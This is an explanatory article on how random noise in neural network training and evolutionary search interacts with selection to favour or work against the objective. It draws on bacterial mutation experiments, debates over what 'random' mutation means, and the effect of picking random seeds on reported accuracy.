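# When random variation in AI training and search favours the objective

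## What it means for noise to favour an objective

A neural network has parameters θ (also called weights), the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training starts from some setting of these numbers, measures how well the model does, changes the numbers slightly and measures again, often millions of times. The measure is called the objective, and it is either a loss L, where lower is better, or a reward R, where higher is better. It may capture only part of the intended goal, which is what the designers want. Most training uses the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the objective changes fastest, and moves the parameters along it to improve the objective. Evolutionary methods typically do without the gradient. They make altered copies (offspring) of a candidate (the parent), score them and keep the better ones.

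Nearly all of these methods use chance. Engineers usually set the starting parameters at random. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, estimates each gradient from a minibatch, a small random sample of the training examples. Evolutionary methods add random numbers to weights or make random edits to programs. In reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), a model samples its outputs from a probability distribution, so the same parameters can give a good answer on one attempt and a bad one on the next. The scores can also be noisy, for instance when two raters disagree about the same answer.

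This randomness can cancel out, speed up progress on the objective, or push the parameters toward something nobody intended. Telling these cases apart takes some care because "random" can mean several things.

### Blind, unbiased, favouring

A perturbation is a random change to parameters, a program or an update. It is blind if changing the objective while holding the current state fixed would not change its distribution (conditional independence, in statistical terms). It is unbiased if its average, given the current state, is zero. Whether the whole procedure moves toward the objective also depends on selection, meaning any step that keeps, drops or weights perturbations by their measured score.

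Blindness and unbiasedness often go together, which is probably why people confuse them. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, which derives optimisation algorithms from evolutionary theory, models mutation as a draw from a fixed Gaussian distribution with mean zero and the same width in every direction. Such a mutation is both blind and unbiased. But a rule that always subtracts 0.1 from the first parameter, whatever the objective, is blind and biased. Minibatch noise is unbiased without being blind. Wang and Wu (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, write each SGD step as the true gradient plus an error that averages zero, and stress that the size and shape of the error depend on the current parameters and the loss there.

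Whether noise counts as blind also depends on what the current state includes. CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary optimiser, draws its perturbations from a Gaussian whose shape it keeps adjusting toward directions that scored well before. Grimmer therefore contrasts it with true blind mutation. But if the state includes the adjusted shape as well as the parameters, the current generation's draws are blind, because the information about the objective entered earlier, through selection.

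### What zero-mean noise does to the loss

Suppose a perturbation ξ moves the parameters from θ to θ + ξ, with no selection. For small perturbations the expected change in the loss is approximately

E[L(θ + ξ)] − L(θ) ≈ ∇L · E[ξ] + ½ trace(H E[ξξᵀ]).

In the product ∇L · E[ξ], ∇L is the gradient of the loss and E[ξ] is the average displacement caused by the noise. The product is negative when the average displacement is downhill and zero when the noise is unbiased.

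The other term depends on curvature through H, the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and measures how sharply the loss bends in every direction. E[ξξᵀ] records how large the perturbations are in each direction and how the directions vary together; for unbiased noise it equals the noise covariance Σ. When the noise is independent across coordinates, the trace is the sum of curvature times variance over all coordinates. In a bowl, where the loss bends upward in every direction, this sum is positive because a random step uphill raises the loss more than the opposite step lowers it. Zero-mean noise near a minimum therefore raises the expected loss.

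At a saddle, where the loss curves downward in some directions, the curvature term can be negative. Unbiased noise then lowers the expected loss even without selection. Where the loss is perfectly flat, both terms are zero.

Zhang, Li and Ju checked the approximation on real networks in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* (2023). They fine-tuned pretrained models in three settings, added Gaussian noise to the final weights 100 times, and compared the average rise in loss with half the noise variance times the trace of H. The two agreed to within 3%.

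A small example shows how lopsided the effect can be. Take two parameters and the loss

L = ½(x² + 100y²),

a long valley that is gentle along x and steep along y. At the point (1, 0) the loss is 0.5, the gradient is (1, 0), and the curvatures are 1 and 100. Add independent zero-mean noise with variance 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1) to each coordinate. The gradient term is zero. The curvature term is ½(1 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.01) = 0.505, and because the loss is quadratic the figure is exact. The expected loss roughly doubles, from 0.5 to 1.005, and nearly all of the damage comes from the steep direction.

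The same point shows that a blind bias lowers the loss only when the minimum happens to lie in the direction of the bias. Subtracting 0.1 from x lowers the loss by 0.095, but if the minimum were at x = 3, the same step would raise the loss by 0.205.

### The same noise with selection

If the search instead keeps an offspring only when its loss is lower than its parent's, and otherwise keeps the parent, the loss can never rise. With Gaussian noise of the same size, about one offspring in seven is accepted, and the expected change in loss per attempt goes from a rise of 0.505 to a fall of about 0.009. Every accepted offspring has moved toward the minimum in x, because at y = 0 there is no other way to improve. The mutations still don't depend on the objective. Only the acceptance test does, and it turns a symmetric distribution of proposals into movement in one direction.

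*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) derives the average movement that random mutation and selection produce. The procedure repeatedly adds independent zero-mean Gaussian numbers to all the weights of one network, computes the change in loss ΔL, and accepts the mutation with probability min(1, e^(−βΔL)). If it rejects the mutation, it restores the old weights. It needs neither a population of networks nor a gradient computation. A larger β makes the test stricter, and as β goes to infinity, the procedure accepts only mutations that do not raise the loss. The paper shows that in this limit, when mutations are small, the procedure amounts to gradient descent at a fixed speed plus random jitter. The average step is σ/√(2π) down the gradient, where σ is the standard deviation of the mutations.

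But the mutations must be very small for the formula to be accurate. In the valley above, with σ = 0.1, it predicts a fall of 0.040 per attempt, more than four times the actual fall, because most mutations climb the steep wall and so fail. With σ = 0.01, it predicts a fall of 0.0040, while the actual fall is about 0.0025.

In the lenient version, with finite β, weak selection can move the average parameters down the gradient while the average loss rises. Averaged over many runs, the parameters drift like gradient descent with learning rate βσ²/2, and Whitelam and colleagues write the average loss as falling accordingly. But the second-order expansion adds a curvature term of the same order in σ. To leading order, the expected change in loss per attempt is (σ²/2)(trace(H) − β|∇L|²), which at (1, 0) is negative only if β exceeds 101.

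Selection can be more or less strict, and designers sometimes loosen it on purpose. *Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (Collet and Rennard, 2006), a handbook survey, describes simulated annealing, which uses the same kind of acceptance rule but accepts worse candidates more readily at first and less readily over time, so that the search can climb out of a shallow dip before it settles. Noise in the scores also loosens selection, unintentionally. In the valley example, an accepted offspring lowers the loss by only about 0.06 on average, so even modest measurement errors would let some worse offspring through, and the loss could then rise.

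Collet and Rennard also describe the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no search algorithm does better, across all possible problems, than picking candidates at random and remembering the best. The theorem implies that no way of proposing candidates suits every objective. Small steps around the current parent, for example, help only where nearby candidates tend to have related scores. The theorem doesn't show that selection is useless, because random search also selects by keeping the best candidate.

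### Progress despite noise, and progress because of it

A training run can lower the loss even when its noise tends to raise it. Wang and Wu split the expected change in loss over one SGD step into a part that ordinary gradient descent would produce and a part due to the noise, which equals (η²/2) trace(ΣH), where η is the learning rate (which scales each step). Near a minimum the noise part is positive, so SGD makes progress there because the gradient part outweighs it, at least over a single step. To credit the noise itself, one has to compare the procedure with a noiseless version. This is easy for the hill-climber at (1, 0), which doesn't move at all without mutations.

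Measuring the effect of noise over a single step can also miss benefits that appear later. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, argues that noise helps most where slope and curvature are both small, since it can then carry the parameters across a flat or mildly bad stretch to a place where the gradient is useful again. Grimmer gives the example of a maze whose corridors all have the same fitness (biologists' term for a score that selection rewards) and whose walls are lethal. Random mutation spreads a population along the corridors, mutants that stray into the walls die, and eventually some descendants reach the exit, where fitness is higher. Mutations within a corridor don't raise fitness, but the population couldn't reach the exit without them.

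Some noise pushes training toward a different property, flatness. The curvature term is larger where the loss curves sharply, so a procedure repeatedly subject to it will tend to end up in flat minima, low points around which the loss rises slowly. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Cong and colleagues, 2025) studies training that computes the gradient at several randomly perturbed copies of the weights and steps along the average. On a quadratic loss, plain gradient descent keeps lowering the loss only if no direction has curvature above 2/η, where η is the learning rate. In the valley example, that means a learning rate below 0.02. The paper proves that the expected loss also falls for the perturbed version if the curvature stays below a lower limit, which shrinks as the noise grows and rises as the procedure averages over more copies. This condition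 is sufficient but not necessary. In experiments on image classifiers, the largest curvature settled near the lower limit, and the flatter networks had better test accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise to the weights before each gradient computation barely changed test accuracy on an aircraft recognition task, giving 60.4% against 59.8% for SGD. They suspected the gradient term, which averages to zero but can be much larger than the curvature term in any single draw. So they perturbed the weights by +U and by −U and averaged the two gradients, which cancels the gradient term and leaves the curvature term. With several such pairs per step, test accuracy reached 62.3%. The noise had moved the network toward flatness, which lowered training accuracy from 100% to 95.8% but improved accuracy on new images.

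### The Price equation

For a population of candidates there is an exact way to separate what selection did from what changed in the copying. George Price, a theorist of evolution, published it in 1970. Let each candidate i have a parameter value θᵢ and a relative fitness wᵢ, the factor by which its share of the population grows, scaled so that the average of w is one. Let Δθᵢ be the difference between the offspring's value and the parent's. In Frank's notation the change in the population mean is

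Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E[w Δθ].

The covariance is the selection term. It is non-zero when candidates with higher values tend to leave more or fewer copies than those with lower values. The other term, transmission, is the average change in value from parent to copy, weighted by the number of copies each parent leaves.

If two candidates in the valley are at x = 0.9 and x = 1.1, and selection discards the worse one and doubles the better, the covariance is −0.1 and the mean moves from 1.0 to 0.9. Unbiased copying causes no further change on average. If copying instead adds 0.15 to x on average, the transmission term is +0.15 and the mean ends at 1.05, higher than it started, even though selection favoured the lower value. *Qualia & Natural Selection* (2025), which applies the equation to the evolution of consciousness, makes the general point that the selected result is no longer stable once transmission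 is much larger than selection.

Grimmer points out that blind, zero-mean mutation makes the transmission term vanish, so that selection alone moves the mean parameters. This is not true of the loss. If L replaces θ in the equation, a population of identical copies at (1, 0) has no variation, so the selection term is zero, but mutation raises the mean loss by 0.505 through the transmission term. Selection has to offset this increase each generation to keep the mean loss from rising, and the increase is smaller where the loss is flat. Grimmer cites experiments with digital organisms in which high mutation rates favoured robustness to mutation over peak fitness, an effect biologists call "survival of the flattest".

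The equation also shows where bias can enter. Frank rewrites the selection term as the product of the covariance matrix of the population's parameters and the slope of fitness with respect to them. A population that varies a lot in one direction and little in another will therefore move mostly along the first, even if the score favours neither direction. The score can also introduce bias if w reflects something besides the objective. In the transmission term, Frank distinguishes changes that correlate with performance from changes that are independent of it. His example of an independent change is weight decay, a common training technique that pulls every parameter toward zero regardless of the data.

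The equation is a form of bookkeeping that holds for any change, and Grimmer calls it tautological. He also objects that Frank's broader scheme divides algorithms into parts without explaining where the parts come from, and that the noise term is an afterthought. The objection is fair, and it limits the equation's use here to locating a bias. Establishing how large the bias is and whether it lasts beyond one generation takes a model of the particular noise or a measurement.

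### Four questions for each case

The cases that follow run from bacteria to language models, and the same questions apply to each.

1. Where does the noise enter: the starting point, the data, the parameters, the outputs or the scores?
2. Is it blind, given the current state?
3. What couples it to the objective? This may be an acceptance test, a weighting by score, the gradient, or nothing.
4. Which way does any bias point: toward the objective, toward another property such as flatness, or nowhere?

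The hill-climber in the valley adds blind noise to its parameters. The acceptance test couples this noise to the loss, which biases the search toward the objective. Without the test, the average position stays at (1, 0), but the expected loss still rises by 0.505.

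## Bacterial mutation experiments and the meaning of random

In bacteria, the noise comes from mutations, which are changes in DNA that a cell passes on to its descendants. They arise when the cell makes a small error in copying its DNA or when chemical damage alters it. Most biologists hold that mutations are random with respect to fitness, but for a long time they rarely said what "random" meant. Their attempts to define it led to conditional independence, the idea behind the definition of a blind perturbation.

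### The fluctuation test

When a virus attacks a bacterial culture, the cloudy liquid clears within hours as the cells die. Later it often turns cloudy again, because a few resistant cells have survived and multiplied. Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, asked whether these cells were already resistant when the virus arrived or became resistant through contact with it. The mutation hypothesis is that resistance arises by accident during ordinary growth, and the virus kills the cells without it. The acquired immunity hypothesis is that every cell has the same small chance of surviving an attack, and survivors pass their immunity on.

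The only way to test a cell for resistance is to add virus, and a survivor's offspring are resistant on either hypothesis, so testing single cells can't distinguish between the hypotheses. Luria and Delbrück therefore compared whole cultures. They grew many of them separately, each from a small number of sensitive cells, spread them on plates with an excess of virus and counted the colonies that grew.

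If cells acquire immunity on contact, the counts should follow a Poisson distribution. This distribution describes the number of rare, independent events among many chances, and its variance equals its mean. If mutations happen during growth, the number of mutations per culture is also Poisson, but the experimenter counts the mutants' descendants. A mutation in the last generation leaves one resistant cell, while one ten generations earlier leaves about a thousand. Early mutations are rarer because fewer cells exist at that stage, but each leaves proportionally more descendants, so every generation of growth contributes the same number of resistant cells to the final count on average.

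Suppose each culture grows from one cell through 20 doublings, to about a million cells, with an average of one mutation per culture. The expected number of resistant cells is then 10. But 37% of cultures will have none, and about one in a hundred will have at least 100. With acquired immunity and the same average, 99% of cultures would have between 3 and 18, and almost none would reach 100. Luria and Delbrück compared the mutation hypothesis to a slot machine, which usually returns less than the player puts in but occasionally pays a jackpot.

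Occasional cultures, known as jackpots, contained up to 100 times the median number of resistant cells, according to the summary in Cairns, Overbaugh and Miller (1988), *The origin of mutants*. That paper went on to challenge the usual interpretation of the result. The jackpots also explained why Luria and Delbrück's earlier measurements of the proportion of resistant cells had varied from day to day. The two later realised that the mutation hypothesis predicts such fluctuations.

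But Luria and Delbrück compared only two pure hypotheses, mutation during growth and acquired immunity. Holmes, Ghafari and colleagues (2017), in *Luria-Delbrück, revisited*, added a third, in which some mutations arise during growth and others on contact with the virus. They simulated 30 million cultures for each of 1,681 combinations of the two mutation rates and compared the results with the 1943 counts, using a Bayesian method that penalises a model for extra parameters. Acquired immunity alone failed, while mutation during growth and the mixed model did about equally well, although neither closely fitted one of the two main data sets.

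A small late contribution is hard to exclude because it affects only the low end of the distribution. In the example above, an average of 0.1 late mutants per culture would lower the share of cultures with no resistant cells from 37% to 33% and leave the jackpots unchanged. The reanalysis shows that the 1943 data can't rule out the possibility that the virus caused some of the mutations, but it isn't evidence that the virus did. Holmes and colleagues point out that bacteria have ways of acquiring heritable immunity, such as CRISPR, a system that stores fragments of viral DNA in the cell's own DNA.

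Joshua and Esther Lederberg provided more direct evidence in 1952 with a technique called replica plating. They pressed velvet onto a plate of bacteria and used it to stamp the same pattern onto plates containing virus or an antibiotic. Where resistant colonies grew on a copy, the Lederbergs took cells from the same spot on the original plate. By repeating the procedure, they could obtain pure resistant cultures without exposing those cells or their ancestors to the virus or antibiotic. Cairns and colleagues accept such experiments as final proof that at least some mutations arise before they can be useful.

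### Directed mutation

That leaves open whether all mutations arise this way. Cairns and colleagues argued that the classical experiments could not have detected directed mutation, in which cells produce the changes they need. Resistance to a virus or to streptomycin appears only several generations after the DNA has changed, so a cell that mutated on the plate would die before it could benefit. The group therefore looked for a mutation that takes effect at once, under conditions that do not kill cells without it.

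Their main experiment used a strain of the common gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* that couldn't digest lactose because of a defect in one gene. On plates where lactose was the only food, these cells stopped growing but survived. An average of 20 colonies appeared within 48 hours, and about 8 more appeared each day after that. When the researchers added the lactose one or three days late, the whole sequence shifted by the same amount. The delay remained when they added a chemical that switches on the lactose genes but can't serve as food.

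As a control, they tested the same plates for resistance to valine, an amino acid that inhibits the growth of this strain. Valine resistance didn't help the cells grow on lactose, and the number of resistant cells didn't rise. Cairns and colleagues concluded that the starving population had some way of "producing (or selectively retaining) only the most appropriate mutations". In another strain, cells could grow only if they deleted a stretch of viral DNA. The deletion never appeared in cultures grown without selection, but it occurred in at least one cell in 100 million when the two sugars that made it useful were present.

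Both results turned out to have other explanations. John Mittler and Richard Lenski reported in 1990 that starving cells make the same deletion when the two sugars are absent, which suggests that starvation triggers it. Hendrickson and colleagues (2002) studied a related strain whose defective lactose gene still works a little. Cells that happen to have extra copies of the gene grow slowly on lactose, and those with still more copies grow faster. Each extra copy raises the chance that one will mutate back to full function.

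Cairns and colleagues had considered slow growth and concluded that the valine control ruled it out. But extra copies of the lactose gene wouldn't make valine resistance more common, so the control would give the same result even if Hendrickson and colleagues are right. Wagner (2012), in *The Role of Randomness in Darwinian Evolution*, thinks these better data answer the challenge.

### Candidate meanings of "random"

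The dispute was about whether mutations occur independently of their usefulness, which is only one of several meanings of "random". In a philosophy master's thesis, *How Random is Random Mutation?*, Burger (2025) also distinguishes equal probability, unpredictability and the absence of a cause.

Some mutations are more probable than others. DNA is a string of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. Swaps between A and G or between C and T, called transitions, are typically twice as frequent as all other swaps (transversions) combined, although there are twice as many kinds of transversion. This is because transitions swap chemically similar letters, such as A and G. Some sites in the genome also mutate at least ten times as often as others.

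Mutations have causes, including radiation and many chemicals. How unpredictable they are depends partly on what the observer knows. Wagner calls events random when they fit a stated expectation, so he accepts that whether DNA changes count as random can change as biologists learn more. Unpredictability is irrelevant to whether variation favours the objective. Anyone who knows the starting value and the algorithm can predict a computer's pseudorandom numbers exactly, yet those numbers may be unrelated to the search's objective.

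Independence of usefulness is closer to what biologists mean by "random", but taken literally it is also false. Merlin (2010) explains in *Evolutionary Chance Mutation* that the biologists who combined Darwin's theory with genetics between the 1930s and 1950s (the Modern Synthesis) already knew of counterexamples. Sudden heat, for example, can raise mutation rates across the whole genome just when a badly adapted population would gain from new variation. Mutation is then correlated with need because the same change in the environment causes both. But the heat doesn't specifically raise the rate of mutations that confer heat tolerance.

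Merlin concludes that a mutation is a matter of "evolutionary chance" unless a physical or chemical process specifically causes it, in an exclusively adaptive way, in response to the environment. She defends this reading against Eva Jablonka and Marion Lamb, who argue that some mechanisms that raise mutation rates under stress make mutations non-random, because the mutations come when and where the organism needs them. Her definition handles the heat example well. But read strictly, the word "exclusively", which she puts in brackets, would let mutations count as chance even if the mechanism behind them produced the needed mutation nine times out of ten.

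Wagner argues that mutations are random with respect to fitness because they don't preferentially increase it, much as a haphazard change to a machine is more likely to break it than to improve it. He adds that mutations can still have orderly effects on what DNA builds, such as proteins, gene circuits and networks of chemical reactions, and that this order makes adaptation easier.

But the share of helpful changes depends on the starting point as well as on the process that produces them. In the valley example, about one blind mutation in seven lowers the loss at (1, 0). At (1, 1), high on the steep wall, about half do, even though the mutations are generated in the same way.

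### Conditional independence

Razeto-Barry and Vecchi (2017) argue in *Mutational randomness as conditional independence and the experimental vindication of mutational Lamarckism* that earlier definitions of mutational randomness are too wide, too narrow or wrong to relate only two things. They see randomness as a relation among three things and conditional independence as the right concept for it. They had already argued in a conference paper, *Mutational Lamarckism and the Modern Synthesis view of mutational randomness*, that neither correlation nor plain independence was adequate.

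One way to write such a condition uses m for the mutation, s for the current physical state of the cell and its surroundings, and u for what would be useful:

P(m | s, u) = P(m | s).

The condition is that, once the state is known, knowing which mutations would be useful doesn't improve a prediction of which will occur. Heat-induced mutation can meet this condition because temperature is part of the state. It would fail if the usefulness of heat tolerance made a further difference to which mutations occur. This is hard to test in nature because the same heat damages DNA and makes tolerance useful. Cairns and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with lactose, and used their chemical switch to try to separate its effect on the genes from its value as food. The test is easier in an algorithm, because one can rerun the same perturbation code from the same state with a different objective.

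The table compares two invented mutation processes. Each entry is the probability that a new mutation is of the given type. Within each process, the only thing that varies is which trait would be useful.

| Mutation gives | Skewed process, lactose use useful | Skewed process, valine resistance useful | Responsive process, lactose use useful | Responsive process, valine resistance useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
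| Lactose use | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Valine resistance | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The skewed process makes one mutation 90 times as likely as another, but it is blind because its two columns are identical. The responsive process is directed, despite being nearly uniform, because its probabilities shift toward whatever is useful.

A high rate of useful mutations doesn't show that a process is directed, because an undirected process can have a higher rate than a directed one. When the bacteria need to use lactose, 90% of the skewed process's mutations help, compared with 40% of the responsive process's. If each need arises half the time, the skewed process still has the higher average, at 45.5% against 40%.

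The table leaves out the total number of mutations. If heat damage makes every mutation ten times as frequent, useful and harmful ones both arrive ten times as fast. The process is still blind, because the increase depends on temperature. But if cells raised their overall mutation rate because a change would be useful, with physical conditions held fixed, the process would no longer be blind. The probabilities in the table would stay the same, but the number of mutations would depend on need. Razeto-Barry and Vecchi therefore hold that a mutation process needn't target particular parts of the genome to count as Lamarckian, the usual term for mutation directed at the organism's needs.

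### Protected genes in a plant

A bias can also be useful without responding to need. Monroe, Srikant and colleagues (2022), in *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana*, claimed that a small flowering plant has lower mutation rates in its most important genes. To find mutations before selection could remove the harmful ones, they used lines of plants in which each generation grows from a single, randomly chosen seed. They started with 107 existing lines that had gone through 24 generations and added 400 new ones. In the combined data, they found mutations 58% less frequent inside genes than in nearby DNA. The abstract gives a reduction of two-thirds for essential genes, while the results section gives 37%.

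Monroe and colleagues' explanation is that important genes tend to have chemical features associated with better DNA repair. These and other physical features accounted for over 90% of the variance in the pattern of mutations around genes. The researchers compared the plant's mutations to loaded dice that seldom roll low numbers, and presented the finding as a challenge to the idea that mutation has no direction.

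Monroe and colleagues drew part of their evidence from variation among 1,135 wild plants. Genes vary less than the DNA around them, which could mean that they mutate less or that selection has removed harmful variants. To decide between these explanations, they used Tajima's *D*, a statistic sensitive to the proportion of rare variants, and concluded that lower mutation was the main cause. Charlesworth and Jensen (2022), in *Population Genetic Considerations Regarding Evidence for Biased Mutation Rates in Arabidopsis thaliana*, built a model with the same mutation rate everywhere, in which 45% of the sites within genes were neutral and the rest were under strong selection. The model produced the same pattern in *D* for a wide range of selection strengths, so the statistic can't establish that the mutation rates differ. Charlesworth and Jensen didn't re-examine the evidence from the experimental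 lines, which other critics had challenged.

In *Author Correction* (2023), Monroe and colleagues reported a further problem with one of the supporting data sets, from 64 leaves. Their code had mapped half of the sequencing reads twice, which may have caused more sequencing errors to be counted as mutations. They maintain that errors alone can't explain how those variants are distributed, and they changed none of their results.

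Even if the whole effect is real, it is compatible with blind mutation. Charlesworth and Jensen note that uneven mutation rates don't imply that a mutation becomes more likely when selection favours it, and that Monroe and colleagues don't claim this. If the rules changed so that low numbers won, the loaded dice would still roll high. Likewise, if a gene stopped being essential but kept the same chemical features, its mutation rate would presumably stay low.

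Monroe and colleagues argue that past selection could have produced such a bias. Charlesworth and Jensen doubt this, because mutation rates are already so low that reducing them further brings very little advantage. They also find it unclear how the bias would make beneficial mutations more frequent relative to harmful ones. A gene that mutates less often will have fewer beneficial mutations as well as fewer harmful ones.

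### Changing the mix of mutations in *E. coli*

Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, changed the bias deliberately. In ordinary *E. coli*, about 54% of single-letter mutations are transitions, compared with the 33% expected if all swaps were equally likely. They deleted various DNA repair genes to make six strains with biases ranging from 97% transitions to 98% transversions. They then let many lines of each strain accumulate mutations while keeping selection weak. From these lines and ordinary *E. coli*, they picked 694 clones with a single new mutation and measured how fast each grew relative to its immediate ancestor.

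The strains that produced mainly transversions had the highest share of beneficial mutations. Those that produced even more transitions than ordinary *E. coli* had up to ten times fewer. Sane and colleagues had predicted this from the bacterium's history. Many of the available transitions have already occurred and selection has kept the beneficial ones, so few of those are left. More beneficial transversions are still available because far fewer transversions have occurred.

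The effect on adaptation could be large. One of the transversion-heavy strains mutates about 250 times as fast as ordinary *E. coli*, but Sane and colleagues estimate that in a rich medium it generates beneficial mutations about 650 times as fast.

None of this requires the cells to respond to need. Deleting a repair gene changes which errors go uncorrected, regardless of which mutations would be useful. The mutations also arose on a rich medium before the researchers measured growth in a rich medium and in a poorer one with glucose, so the glucose medium can't have influenced which mutations occurred. The pattern appeared in both media. An evolutionary algorithm's success rate could jump similarly after a switch to a kind of edit it had rarely tried, even if the new edits were just as blind as the old ones.

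The historical explanation isn't fully secure. Earlier simulations had predicted that reversing any long-standing bias would help, but reversing the balance between mutations toward G or C and mutations toward A or T made no difference. Some of the transition-heavy strains also differed from one another for reasons the study couldn't identify.

### The case for long-term directed mutation

A minority of researchers think that past selection influences individual mutations in a much more specific way. In *An abstract model of nonrandom, non-Lamarckian mutation in evolution*, Vasylenko and Livnat (2026) defend interaction-based evolution, the theory that the probability of a particular mutation depends on information the genome has accumulated over many generations. They reject the Lamarckian idea that organisms sense what they need in their immediate environment and mutate accordingly.

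Their main evidence concerns the sickle-cell mutation, which protects against malaria in people with one copy and causes a serious blood disease in people with two. An earlier study found that new cases of the mutation arise significantly more often in sub-Saharan Africans than in northern Europeans, and more often in the gene where it is protective than at the equivalent place in a related gene where it isn't. A second study found something similar for a mutation that protects against sleeping sickness. *Mutation and evolution* (2024) likewise argues that biologists should revisit the fluctuation test and measure mutation rates at individual letters of DNA.

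Vasylenko and Livnat illustrate the theory with an estimation-of-distribution algorithm, which generates a sample of candidate solutions, selects the better ones, fits a probability distribution to them and draws the next sample from that distribution. Vasylenko and Livnat say the simulation doesn't model biological mechanisms realistically. The simulation can show that the theory is coherent, but the case that the theory is true of living things rests on data about very few mutations.

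Such mutations would still count as blind, like the draws of CMA-ES, if the state includes the whole genome and the genome alone determines their probabilities. Vasylenko and Livnat reject a stronger claim of randomness, that a mutation's causes have no connection with its biological consequences.

The comparison between Africans and Europeans can't show that mutation responds to current need, because the two groups differ in their genomes as well as in their exposure to malaria. The theory doesn't predict such a response either. If a population moved somewhere free of malaria, the sickle-cell mutation should at first keep arising at the same rate.

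## Random seeds and the order of training data

The "random" numbers in a training run come from a pseudorandom number generator, a fixed rule that turns a single starting number, the seed, into a long sequence. The training program uses this sequence to set the initial parameters, shuffle the data and make its other random choices. A second run with the same seed and code gets the same numbers, so unlike bacterial mutations, which are hard to predict, these numbers can be predicted by anyone who has the seed.

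This usually does no harm, because the generator's output doesn't depend on the objective. *Pseudorandomness in Central Force Optimization* (Formato, 2010) defines pseudorandom numbers similarly, as numbers that are exactly known but arbitrary and uncorrelated with the landscape of the search. Formato's algorithm uses no random variables. It moves a set of probes through the space of candidate solutions under simulated gravity, and it works better when the probes start from varied, arbitrary positions. Formato chose these positions without regard to the function being searched, but they strongly affected the results. On a test function whose highest value is −3, eleven runs that differed only in where the probes started found best values between −3.001 and −89.4.

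A poor random number generator can harm training. One such generator starts at 0 and repeatedly multiplies by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. This gives 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1 and so on, until all 16 numbers have appeared and the cycle repeats. Even and odd numbers alternate, although the order looks jumbled. If a training program darkens a picture whenever the number is odd, and the data set alternates between cats and dogs, every dog picture will be dark, and the model may learn to recognise dogs by their darkness.

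### Martin-Löf randomness and limited tests

Pseudorandom noise can be called unbiased only if the sequence behaves like a typical random one, because once the seed is known, the next perturbation is certain and there is nothing to average over. *Random Scattering of Bits by Prediction* (Ratsaby, 2009) describes the definition of typical that many consider the most satisfactory, by the logician Per Martin-Löf. Under his definition, an infinite sequence of zeros and ones is random if it passes every statistical test that a computer program can carry out.

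No pseudorandom generator's output is Martin-Löf random. With a 64-bit seed, a generator can produce at most 2⁶⁴ different sequences, and a program could in principle try every seed until it found the right one. A million fair coin flips would almost never match any of these sequences. The standard is also too lax for a training run, which is finite. Putting a million zeros in front of a Martin-Löf random sequence leaves it random, but a run that used only those zeros would have no noise.

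Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, study how to predict the results of computations that are too long to run. One of their examples is whether a very distant digit of π is a 7. The answer is fixed, but a predictor without the time to compute it should presumably assign this a probability of 10%. Their algorithm uses predictions from a collection of experts, and they prove that it eventually predicts as well as any expert that is optimal on some part of the sequence. The proof assumes that the outcomes are truly random. To extend it to fixed sequences, they would need a weaker notion of randomness, which defines when a sequence is random relative to a limited class of experts, such as those that run in polynomial time (roughly, programs whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows).

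They knew of no satisfactory definition. The obvious definition, they suggest, is that the sequence has every property that random sequences have with probability 1 and that one of the experts can check.

An analysis of training needs this second, limited kind of randomness. Training is a limited test. It combines the noise with gradients and adds up the results over many steps, but an ordinary optimiser doesn't search through 2⁶⁴ seeds. Treating the noise as unbiased goes wrong only if those sums differ from what true randomness would give. The alternating generator is dangerous because its pattern is simple enough to change them.

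The limit has to be on computing time, as a result in Ratsaby helps to show. It concerns rules that pick bits out of a sequence, deciding on each bit before reading it. The share of ones among the picked bits can stray further from one half if the rule takes a longer program to describe, or if the sequence has a short description. A pseudorandom sequence has a very short description, its generator and seed, so the result does not guarantee a share near one half. A short program could recover the seed by trying them all and then pick only ones, but the training run is protected because this program would take far too long.

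For finite sequences, cryptographers require that no efficient test can distinguish a generator's output from truly random bits. This standard assumes that the seed is drawn at random. If a researcher chooses the seed after seeing the results, passing this or any other test of randomness doesn't guarantee that the noise is independent of the objective. Suppose the researcher trains with 10,000 sequences of genuine coin flips and keeps the one that gives the best test score. That sequence still passes every test of randomness it passed before, but it is no longer independent of the test set because the researcher selected it by its score. Blindness is the same conditional independence between noise and objective as in the mutation debate, so inspecting the noise alone can't establish it.

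### Picking the best of many seeds

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, measured how much choosing the seed can improve accuracy. He trained a small image classifier for 30 seconds with each of 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 60,000 small images in ten classes. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Picard notes that computer vision researchers widely regard a gap as large as the 1.82 points between the worst and best seeds as a significant improvement.

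Longer training didn't remove the differences. With 500 seeds and twice the training time, the average rose to 90.70%, but individual runs still ranged from 90.14% to 91.41%. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, he fine-tuned three pretrained networks with 50 seeds each. The gap between the best and worst seeds was just under half a percentage point for each network. All the runs for a given network started from the same pretrained weights, so the variation would probably be larger when training from scratch.

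The spread in accuracy between seeds stays the same after training has converged. This shows that more training doesn't erase the differences between runs, but not that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, as Picard concludes. If accuracies were normally distributed with the measured mean and spread, one would expect the best of 10,000 seeds to reach about 90.9%, slightly more than the best seed did. To show that a seed is intrinsically better, someone would have to find that it also does well with other networks or data.

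Selection can also happen unintentionally. Researchers adjust a model, rerun it and keep the changes that seem to help, but some of those changes only alter the random numbers. Picard adds that major computer vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year and that reviewers favour high scores. He suspects that many results are overstated, though he doesn't think recent methods fail.

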